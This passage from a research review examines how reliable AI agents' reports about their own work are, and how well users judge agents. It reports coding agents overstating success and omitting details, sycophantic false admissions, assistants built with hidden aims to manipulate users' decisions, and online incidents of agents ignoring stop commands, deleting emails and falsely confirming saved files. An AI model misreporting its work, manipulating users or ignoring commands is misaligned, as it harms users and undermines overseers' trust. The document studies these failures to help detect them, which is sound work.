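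Altering the sites lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these agents, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The share that ended in a false claim of success may be lower, because an agent can declare a run finished while saying that part of the job failed. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs on altered sites that it declared finished had failed.

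If a site falsely confirms a change and the agent reports it, the report is wrong but not an overclaim, because the agent's own record supports it. The agent could have caught the mistake by reloading the page. Agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this type of false confirmation. An auditor would also have to check the site itself, because the agent's log contains the same false confirmation.

People also did 140 of the tasks. Their success rate on altered sites was 10.0 points lower on the first attempt and 5.7 points lower when they repeated the task. This suggests most of the problems were avoidable, but the participants did the tasks themselves, so the study has no reports from users of an agent.

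The final state alone may also not be enough to check an agent's report. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the successes recorded on an earlier customer-service benchmark involved procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check. An agent could therefore truthfully report finishing a job that it had done in a forbidden way. A scoring program can also fail an agent for misreading what the task required. In one document-editing task, Kumar and colleagues found that the agent had carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed a different style from the one the program expected. The agent's report that it was done was therefore mistaken about the task rather than about its own actions.

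### What agents leave out

An entirely true report can also leave a user poorly informed. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at four points in each of 37 coding tasks and wrote questions about the state of the work, including failed attempts and remaining risks. A language model then answered 4,799 of these questions using different sources.

| What the reader could see | Questions answered correctly |
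|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. They could therefore have supplied most of the missing information, but a user would have had to know what to ask. In one task, an agent identified a risk that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices. It did not explain the condition in its reports, so the model that read only the reports couldn't recover it. Even in 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, the gap between the reports and the full record was 34.8 points at the last checkpoint.

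Readers missed information more often because the agent gave too little detail than because it left something out entirely. Two human annotators examined 195 pieces of information that readers had failed to recover from the reports. One judged that the agent had mentioned 55% of them without enough detail and had never mentioned 42%. The other put these figures at 59% and 34%. Auditors who check reports against a list of topics could overlook this problem, since a brief mention may satisfy the list without telling the user what happened.

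The test favours the full record because the researchers drew the questions from it, and a useful report has to leave things out. To address this, Xu and colleagues asked two language models which questions in a sample would matter to someone supervising the work. The gap was still 36.1 points on the questions both models considered relevant. No human supervisors took part, so the study doesn't show how often the omissions would have changed anyone's decision.

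### Reports that developers challenged

Real coding sessions include a human participant, which these tests lack. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories. A language model searched each session for points where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of these candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

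The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, it said that a feature worked or that tests had passed, and the developer replied that this was untrue. The figure is a share of developers' objections, so it doesn't measure how many of the agents' reports were false. It can rise without agents misreporting more often if they improve at other things.

Tang and colleagues found that misreporting's share of episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections per user message fell overall. But when they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period. The overall rise may therefore come partly from the change in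 the mix of sessions.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at these objections. They started with 1,221 instances of misreporting found by Tang and colleagues and returned to the original transcripts in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. This produced 395 claims from 297 cases, each with a user's challenge, an agent's admission or correction, and the researchers' own judgement.

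The researchers did not treat the admission as proof. They compared each claim with the code, command output and other evidence in the transcript, and classified a claim only if this evidence contradicted it or fell short of supporting it. They classified 339 claims and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. Two of them coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of .757 across the 11 detailed categories. These categories form four groups:

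| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said that a set of changes contained its fix, but the set had been merged before the fix existed |

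Some claims belong to more than one group, so the counts add up to more than 339. Many of the false claims accompanied real work. The agent that used the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. An auditor who looked only at the test results would have found nothing wrong, but the user could see that the original request still showed conflicts.

After a challenge, resolving the problem took 4.3 further user turns on average, with a median of three. The agents' recorded response and working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6. This excludes the time users spent reading, testing and deciding what to write, which is unknown.

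Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. The difference shrank but remained when Yang and colleagues removed the messages that contained the original challenge. False reports may not be the only cause. Users also get annoyed when the software doesn't work, and the researchers did not match the two groups of messages by task.

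### Errors that nobody challenged

A case enters the collection of admitted claims only if the user notices a problem, objects in the chat and gets an admission from the agent. The collection therefore leaves out errors users never noticed, errors they fixed without objecting, and false claims the agent kept defending.

This can distort the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose agents make 100 false claims of completion and 100 false claims about the cause of a bug. If users challenge 50 of the first kind but only five of the second, and the agent admits every error, 91% of the collected cases will be false claims of completion. Overstated success could make up 69.3% of the classified claims partly because users notice it when they try the software, while a wrong explanation may never cause a visible problem.

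The same filter makes trends hard to interpret. Objections per message fell over the period that Tang and colleagues studied, but logs of objections don't show whether agents improved or developers checked their work less closely.

To avoid relying on users, Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of other SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each. They checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%). That percentage has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way from sampling alone. Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

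"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" because it also covers claims that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it, some of which may have been true. But the researchers left a claim unresolved if they lacked the evidence to judge it, so the 37.24% excludes any false claims among these. One researcher annotated the reports and another checked the annotations, so there weren't two independent sets of labels to compare. The sample comes from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and it may underrepresent work they abandoned.

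The random sample was used to test FaithDetector, an automated auditor that Yang and colleagues built with the language model GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector checks a report against the records that preceded it, looking for the kinds of problem found in the admitted cases. It doesn't see any later challenge or admission, so it can examine reports that no user has questioned.

The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It flagged 87.0% of the claims they had labelled unfaithful, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged had that label. The same model, given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, flagged 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were labelled unfaithful. The published rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. The share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim was higher, at 37%, because most reports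 contain several claims.

FaithDetector's result differed from the researchers' label in one case where an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file existed. The difference was over how much evidence a claim needs, and the record alone could not settle it. The researchers both designed the detector and supplied the labels, and they acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors.

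### When an admission may be false

An agent might withdraw a correct claim because the user objected to it, since language models sometimes echo a view that the user has expressed, a tendency known as sycophancy. The agent's admission is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even though it goes against the agent's earlier report. For example, a user running an old version of the program might report that a working fix has failed. If the agent apologises and agrees, an auditor who reads only the conversation will see that the two accounts match and make the same mistake.

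Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the record, but they knew that the agent had admitted each error, which may have made them more inclined to find one. The 56 unresolved claims can't be used to measure how common false admissions are, because any of them could be a real error for which the transcript lacked the necessary code or output. If all 56 were false admissions and the researchers classified the other claims correctly, false admissions would make up 14% of the 395. A more direct test would be to challenge agents on claims that the record supports and count how often the agents withdraw them.

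## A one-month deployment that set self-description, user ratings and logs side by side

A developer can often catch a coding agent's false report by running the software, but users of a companion agent (a chatbot built for continuing personal conversation) have no such test for whether it remembers or understands them. In September 2026, the developers of one such agent, Lita, published a study that compared the agent's description of itself with its users' ratings and with its logs and source code. Two of Lita's three memory stores had never worked as designed, although Lita talked fluently throughout the one-month deployment.

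### How the audit worked

Nine of the researchers' colleagues used Lita in Japanese on Slack, a workplace chat service, for about 32 days. Lita could start conversations as well as reply. It stored facts from past conversations in a long-term memory, observations about each person's behaviour in a user model, and notes about itself in a self-narrative. Everyday things such as a washing machine or frozen dumplings often prompted the notes about itself.

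To produce the self-description, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, distilled the notes in the self-narrative into a short set of statements, which one of the researchers edited. The final seven included "Lita feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone". Participants rated how well each statement fitted Lita and picked the most and least representative ones. These questions were part of an anonymous 70-item questionnaire that also asked about Lita's memory and the participants' relationship with Lita.

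The researchers then checked claims by looking for the behaviour or mechanism behind them in the chat logs, the full history of memory writes and the code. They marked each claim supported, contradicted or unresolved. They had to give a reason for each unresolved outcome so that readers could distinguish a claim nobody had checked from one the evidence couldn't settle. They checked only two of the seven statements this way and listed the other five as unresolved because they had not audited them. They also examined three questionnaire items about memory and understanding.

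### A test that could never succeed

Long-term memory worked. It kept all 253 facts that Lita wrote to it, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once.

The other two stores were meant to give more weight to recurring observations. Each new entry started with a confidence of 0.3. If it matched a stored entry, the software would merge the two and raise the confidence. When a store was full, the software would delete the entry with the lowest confidence.

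The software split each entry at spaces and counted two entries as a match only if they had at least three words in common. Written Japanese has no spaces between words, so the software treated each whole entry as a single word. Even two identical entries would therefore share only one "word", too few to match. Among the 50 self-narrative entries left at the end, none of the 1,225 possible pairs shared a word.

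Lita wrote 402 observations about users and 184 notes about itself. The software never merged any of them, and every confidence score stayed at 0.3. Because the scores were all equal, the software deleted the oldest entry when it was meant to delete the lowest-scoring one. It also inserted eight self-narrative entries into every prompt. These were meant to be the best established entries but were the oldest ones remaining. The deployed code never called two other routines, one for weekly consolidation and one for removing weak entries.

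The user model discarded 296 of its 402 observations, or 73.6%. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the least talkative. Across the ten accounts in the logs, the model tended to keep a smaller share of observations about users who sent more messages, with a correlation of −.59. The researchers conclude that the fault destroyed the records of the most engaged users fastest.

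That conclusion needs some qualification. The most talkative user still had slightly more observations in the store than the least talkative one. Even when it works properly, a store of fixed size tends to keep a smaller share of a longer list, though merging would reduce the loss. One of the ten accounts belonged to a researcher. With so few accounts, a correlation of −.59 is not significant at the usual 5% level. The clearer problem is that the software kept the latest observations whether or not they were typical of the person.

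The fault is the study's best-supported finding, because it follows from the code and the logged confidence scores and doesn't depend on nine people's opinions. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar faults that IBM found while building agent memory, including a memory-writing routine that never ran and a merging step that silently dropped the count of lessons supporting each guideline. Checking that a store is growing would reveal missing writes, but it would not have revealed Lita's fault. Lita's stores kept receiving new entries, so someone had to look at the merges or the confidence scores.

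*MemAudit* (2026) tested several memory systems with simulated users and found that agents could complete a task and satisfy the user without keeping a recoverable record of what they had learned about that user.

### The ratings beside the records

The researchers expressed most average ratings as a percentage of the scale's range, so that 0% is the lowest possible rating, 50% the midpoint and 100% the highest. For example, an average of 5 on a seven-point scale is 66.7%.

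| Claim | Participants' rating | What the records showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound (self-description) | 72.2% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of participants' messages | Supported as a tendency in behaviour |
| Lita remembered past conversations (questionnaire) | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept, 39 retrieved more than once | Supported |
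| Lita understood my interests (questionnaire) | 50.0% | User model never merged an entry and discarded 73.6% | Designed accumulation contradicted; understanding by other routes unresolved |
| Lita understood me (questionnaire) | 24.1% | No direct record | Unresolved |
| Lita feels itself changing through conversations (self-description) | 1 of 9 agreed | Self-narrative never merged an entry | Designed consolidation contradicted; change by other routes unresolved |

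In both rows that contain the word "contradicted", it refers to a mechanism, not to the claim itself. The 106 surviving observations about users and Lita's eight old notes about itself still went into its prompts. Lita may therefore have partly understood some users' interests or changed in some way, so neither claim is an overclaim.

Only the statements about sound and change have all three sources. The other rows compare participants' ratings with the records, because those claims came from the questionnaire, not from Lita's self-description.

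The sources agree on sound, but they aren't fully independent, because the researchers chose which categories of sensory words to count after reading one participant's critique of Lita's style. The evidence on recall is also modest. The logs show that Lita retrieved facts, but not that it used them correctly with the people who credited it with recall. The 66.7% rating has a 95% interval from 50.0% to 81.5%, and one participant complained that Lita brought up a topic again because it had forgotten discussing it.

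Participants distinguished between kinds of self-description. Four of the seven statements were about Lita's tastes, such as finding meaning in small things, and participants agreed with these 72% of the time. They agreed only 22% of the time with the other three, which were about Lita's relations with people, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. All nine participants chose a statement about taste as the most representative, and eight chose one about relations as the least representative.

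### Where the evidence for a claim lies

The researchers explain the pattern by arguing that users can check an agent's self-description only when the evidence is in the agent's behaviour or the users' own experience. Anyone who reads Lita's messages can see whether it keeps mentioning sounds, and participants know whether they felt understood. But participants cannot see how the software stores, merges and deletes entries.

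Users can misjudge an agent's memory because its successes are more visible than its failures. A user notices when an agent mentions something they said last week, and may notice when it forgets, but doesn't notice when it deletes hundreds of observations. The researchers suggest that when users see an agent remember something, they also give it credit for processes they can't see.

Other studies suggest that users may misjudge these processes. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants believed that a chatbot's memory lasted only for a single conversation, and many had other misconceptions about it. The Lita questionnaire didn't ask what participants thought the memory did, so nobody knows whether they believed it accumulated anything.

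*MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two chatbots for managing stress, one of which also had a memory informed by data from a wearable device. Both received summaries of earlier chats, but one user of the simpler version wished it had long-term memory and drew on past conversations. Still, only users of the wearable-informed version praised its memory or its use of their data. This suggests that users can partly check a hidden mechanism once it changes what the agent says.

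Feeling understood can also be a poor guide to what the agent has inferred. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) deployed a companion agent with 19 people for 14 days. In each of 1,093 sessions, the agent estimated the person's emotional state, and the person rated their own state without seeing the estimate. How well users felt understood was only weakly related to how close the estimate was to their own rating. But they were judging the conversation, and an agent can respond sensibly to someone's situation even when its numerical estimate is wrong.

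Lita's developers acknowledge two alternative explanations for the participants' ratings. The first is that participants hardly knew Lita. Seven of the nine typically spent less than five minutes on a session, and participants' messages averaged 20.8 characters. Six described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet. This could explain why participants rejected claims about relationships, but it explains their ratings of Lita's memory less well.

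A randomised trial gives this explanation some support. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had information from a survey, and some had no personal information. Repeated contact did more than personalisation to change how close users felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was. Lita's study had no version without memory, so it can't separate the effects of memory and repeated contact.

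The other rival explanation is that people may hesitate to endorse any statement that sounds intimate, whatever the software did. "Understood my interests" and "understood me" both depend mainly on the user model, but the first was rated 50.0% and the second 24.1%. The researchers say their data can't separate the three explanations. They favour their own because it fits the rejected claims and the memory ratings, and because designers can act on it.

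There are other reasons to doubt that participants gave the hidden processes undeserved credit. The clearest candidate for such credit is the rating for understanding their interests, but its average is exactly at the midpoint, which could reflect no opinion or a mix of praise and criticism. Recall got a higher rating, but it worked, so that rating isn't evidence of undeserved credit.

The explanation also depends on where the researchers locate the evidence for the claim about change. They say the participants have it, but they audit the claim by inspecting the self-narrative software. If the evidence is in the software, participants withheld credit for a process hidden from them, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. A second researcher, who had not seen the ratings, sorted all seven statements into taste and relations the same way as the first, but was unsure about the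 claim about change. Nobody independently checked the later grouping by where the evidence lies.

Participants couldn't have known from their conversations that the merge test had never succeeded, and this narrower part of the argument doesn't depend on the ratings. They may have given Lita credit for a process that never ran, but that remains a hypothesis.

### Replaying the memory with a working test

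To find out what a working test would have done, the researchers replayed all 184 writes to the self-narrative and had GPT-4o judge whether each new entry matched an existing one. A strict criterion required both entries to record the same specific realisation. A looser one required only that the new entry add nothing about Lita that the existing entry didn't already convey, so notes about dumplings and a washing machine could match if both revealed the same trait.

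| Matching test | Entries merged | Entries discarded | Entries that reached a confidence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0 | 134 | 0 |
| Judge, strict criterion | 1 (0.5%) | 133 | 0 |
| Judge, looser criterion | 47 (25.5%) | 87 | 2 |

Lita's software treated an entry as settled once it reached 0.7, which took four merges at 0.1 each. Only two entries reached 0.7, even under the looser criterion. The researchers suggest that an agent's memory should compare what events imply about the agent rather than the events themselves. The replay can't show how a repaired Lita would have behaved, because different merges would have changed its prompts and therefore its later notes.

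A settled entry would also have shown only that Lita had written much the same thing five times, not that it was true. Jayaram and colleagues describe a lesson that many runs supported but that still caused an error. The lesson was to stop loading pages of results when a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was five, so it stopped after the first page.

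The researchers then tested the judge by having two people independently label 100 pairs of entries without seeing its verdicts. Under the looser criterion, one coder marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but they had only nine pairs in common, about as many as expected by chance. Including the pairs that neither marked, they agreed on 58, which gives a kappa of .02. Under the strict criterion, kappa was .08.

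Each coder agreed with the judge somewhat more, at kappas of .28 and .29. Among the 58 pairs on which the coders agreed, the judge had marked 17 as redundant, and the coders endorsed only seven of those. The coders also marked as redundant two of the 41 pairs that the judge had rejected. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimated merge rate from 25.5% to 37.5%. The judge rejected 93% of all the pairs it compared, so even a small error rate among those rejections implies more missed matches than false ones.

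Two pairs are a weak basis for such a correction, and the 95% interval runs from 22.0% to 55.7%. The estimate becomes 63.0% if one coder's labels are taken as correct and 52.2% if the other's are. The coders' near-zero agreement gives no reason to prefer either set of labels.

The judge's decisions also depended on the wording of the question and the language of the instructions. The researchers tried three wordings on the 15 most similar pairs, and the judge merged 100%, 6.7% and 40% of them, respectively. They adopted the third because only its merge rate fell as pairs became less similar. On a set of 398 pairs, the judge marked 5.8% as redundant when the instructions were in Japanese and 0.3% when they were in English.

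This is a known weakness of LLM judges. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even the strongest models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same material in different languages. A later review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports that average agreement in that study was a multi-rater kappa of about .3. The models tested included the version of GPT-4o that judged Lita's notes.

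The replay therefore does not reliably show how much a functioning memory would have merged. This does not affect the finding that the deployed software merged nothing.

### How much the design can support

The auditors had built Lita, so they had its source code and a complete history of its memory writes. They used that access to expose a serious fault in their own software, so a wish to make Lita look good probably didn't drive the results. It is more plausible that their ideas shaped the comparison, because they wrote many of the questions, edited the self-description, grouped the statements and supplied both coders for the replay. The participants worked at the same company, and their jobs routinely involved language models, so other users might have judged Lita differently.

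The self-description is also only indirectly a self-report, because Claude wrote its seven statements from Lita's notes. The notes were in the first person and usually recorded single observations, which Claude combined into general claims in the third person. The eight of nine participants who declined to agree that Lita felt itself changing were therefore responding to Claude's summary of the notes.

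The notes partly reflected their prompt, which included an instruction to record what Lita had "noticed" and two sample openings. Almost all entries (99.5%) began with one of those openings. Lita's conversation instructions banned certain poetic expressions, but its self-narrative instructions did not. These expressions appeared in 17.4% of its notes and about 1% of its messages. Participants were therefore comparing the Lita they had met with a description based on text written under different rules.

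Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers couldn't link anyone's ratings to their logs. They couldn't test, for example, whether the participants who felt least understood were those whose observations the user model discarded most often. They argue that a study can't both protect anonymity and link each person's ratings to the system's mechanisms.

Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, found a partial way around this problem. They printed a code on each veteran's questionnaire that stood for a few broad facts, such as age group and branch of service. Many veterans shared each code, so replies stayed anonymous but still included some information from the administrative record. Lita's developers could have marked questionnaires as coming from heavy or light users, but with nine participants,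 each group would have had only four or five people. Groups that small could have revealed only a very large difference, and finer categories might have identified someone.

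## What human participants misjudge

Lita's users couldn't see how its memory worked, so their ratings revealed little about it. People also misjudge work that an agent does in front of them. How far to trust them depends on whether they are reporting an observation, a feeling or an inference. "The agent told me the meeting was booked" is an observation, and "I was happy with it" reports a feeling. "It saved me an hour" and "it was trying to please me" are inferences, because the person has to work out what would have happened without the agent, or why it behaved as it did.

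### Comparisons that participants cannot see

A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how wrong people can be when they infer how much time AI saved them. It tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without.

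The trial measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the developers forecast −24%. After finishing, they estimated −20%. The measured effect, adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, was +19%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers' own estimate implies 48. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, according to METR (2026), which leaves the size of the slowdown uncertain, but even the lower end is far from −20%.

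The measured figure also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task and typically recorded their screens. They could time a task, but to estimate the effect of AI they had to compare it with a version of the task that they never did. Random assignment made that comparison possible on average, across many tasks. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about .6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but those correlations alone would not have revealed the error about AI.

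It is unclear why they got this wrong. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and more prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that easier work was also faster, but the trial didn't test this.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Neither result clearly differs from zero. METR considers the data unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true saving may be larger. Some developers also found it hard to report their time because they did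 other work while an agent was running. These problems make comparing task times with and without AI, as the first trial did, less dependable with newer tools.

Other evidence on current tools comes mostly from surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be honest, since an agent might build in an hour a dashboard that would have taken a day but that nobody much needed.

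Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. These were extreme cases, so they don't show how far off the typical respondent was. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and measure. The size of the error among people who use current agents is therefore unknown.

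The record of a session doesn't supply the missing comparison either. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code. The estimated time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, but METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, partly because people choose different tasks when they have an agent.

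People whose agents negotiate for them face a similar problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked participants what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how they wanted to negotiate. Agents then bargained with one another on Slack. Anthropic ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, and the other two gave each participant a 50% chance of having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

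Participants with Opus closed about two more deals on average, and Opus obtained $3.64 more for identical items, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. That is a sizeable difference, since the 186 deals in the run that counted averaged about $22. Yet VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that participants did not clearly detect the disadvantage of having the weaker model. They had little chance to, because sellers could see the price their own agent had agreed but not what a stronger agent would have got for the same item.

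ForkLog also reports that participants were broadly satisfied. However, the fairness ratings in The Decoder come from the only run in which participants exchanged goods. Everyone had Opus in that run, so the ratings can't show how people with Haiku judged their deals. Nobody handed over belongings on terms that Haiku had negotiated, and people might have examined those deals more closely if they had.

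### Causes and motives

A participant may know that something went wrong but blame the wrong part of the system. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how to use five aircraft. One adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other how many to send to attack the enemy's. The score depended on the whole sequence of decisions, so players could not easily tell which one had lost them the game.

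The timing of the defence affected scores most, and players who sent defenders late and a few at a time tended to score higher. The timing of the attack made less difference, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser for the failure.

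The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers inferred blame from how people played. After each game, they asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but did not analyse the answers. Holding back the attack also keeps aircraft available for defence, so it may have been a reasonable attempt to fix the right problem. And the difficulty changed with every game, so some players may have been adapting to a new opponent.

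Motives are even harder to identify, since a participant sees only what the agent writes. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) created a case in which the motive was known. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, some had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the rest had one with the same kind of aim and a set of psychological tactics.

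| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Participants who mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Participants who found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
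| Participants who mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Participants who found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of harmful shifts for purchases (35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim alone), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. But they never asked about motives, so their figures count only people who raised the subject themselves, and others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. As a test for manipulation in purchases, an unprompted mention had a sensitivity of 13.2% for one manipulative assistant and 28.9% for the other, with a specificity of 100%. A volunteered suspicion is therefore worth taking seriously, but silence is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. For emotional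 problems, the differences in how often people mentioned a motive could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 39 people.

Suspicion also didn't appear to protect people. In the purchase scenarios, participants mentioned a motive about twice as often when the assistant used tactics, but their decisions shifted to harmful options at nearly the same rate. These are group figures, so they can't show whether the suspicious participants were the ones who resisted.

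### Incidents that users post online

In everyday use, nobody has planted a motive that could serve as the known correct answer. For *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems behaving badly. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only against the user's wishes.

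A language model reduced about 3.4 million posts to 183,420 possible reports. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9. It gave 895 a score of at least 5, the threshold for clear evidence. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility.

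The collection is most useful for showing what can happen. In one report, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring commands to stop. In another, a coding agent twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it had not, and the user lost the data. Some screenshots may be fake or misleading, but one genuine case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory.

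The collection can't show how often such things happen, because nobody knows how many sessions X users had with AI systems. Like the logs of developers' complaints, it misses problems that users didn't notice. It also misses problems they chose not to post or weren't free to share. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the UK medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, which collects patients' reports of side effects despite similar doubts about individual reports.

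Trends are uncertain too. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while possible reports rose only 1.7-fold. General growth in such posts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. But a fivefold increase in agent use would raise the count about as much, even if the rate of misbehavior stayed the same. Several widely used agents came out during those months, and users may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

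The scoring adds further uncertainty. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine models on 52 posts and chose Opus 4.6 because it agreed best with two human reviewers, with a weighted kappa of .77. They had picked those posts partly to include examples of each behaviour. Only about one in 200 of the possible reports reached the threshold, so false alarms matter much more there than in the test. If Opus wrongly passed 0.2% of the posts that should have failed, about 365 of the 895 that passed would be false alarms.

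One user's post about xAI's chatbot Grok mixes observation, inference and feeling. For months, Grok told her about review queues and ticket numbers for edits she had suggested to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. When she confronted it, Grok said the process did not exist. In the post, which Common Dreams quotes, she expressed a feeling, "I got played", and inferred that it was no misunderstanding or glitch and that Grok was "clearly programmed like that".

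The messages are good evidence of what Grok told her, but they don't establish that it meant to fool her. A model without access to the editing system could have produced plausible details without any plan to deceive. Grok's admission, which came after an accusation, doesn't establish intent either. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing scheming from malfunction may be the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data.

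### What satisfaction can show

Participants are the best source on how a session felt, and their behaviour can sometimes confirm what they say. In METR's second experiment, some developers turned down paid work because they didn't want to do half of it without AI. Their refusal is good evidence that they valued the tools, though lower pay than in the first trial probably also put people off. It is weaker evidence that the tools made them faster. A developer can reasonably prefer work that takes longer but feels easier, so the developers in the 2025 trial could have had good reason to like AI while misjudging how much time it saved.

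Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the agent served their interests. In the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, 97.5% of participants found the neutral assistant helpful, although more than a quarter of their decisions shifted to a harmful option. The manipulative assistant that used tactics scored almost 19 points lower in these scenarios, but nearly four in five participants still called it helpful, so the lower rating was far too weak a sign to reveal the manipulation. The paper describes the manipulative assistants' ratings as comparable to the neutral assistant's, which is true of the simpler manipulative assistant in emotional scenarios (86.4% against 87.1%) but not of the one that used tactics in purchase scenarios.

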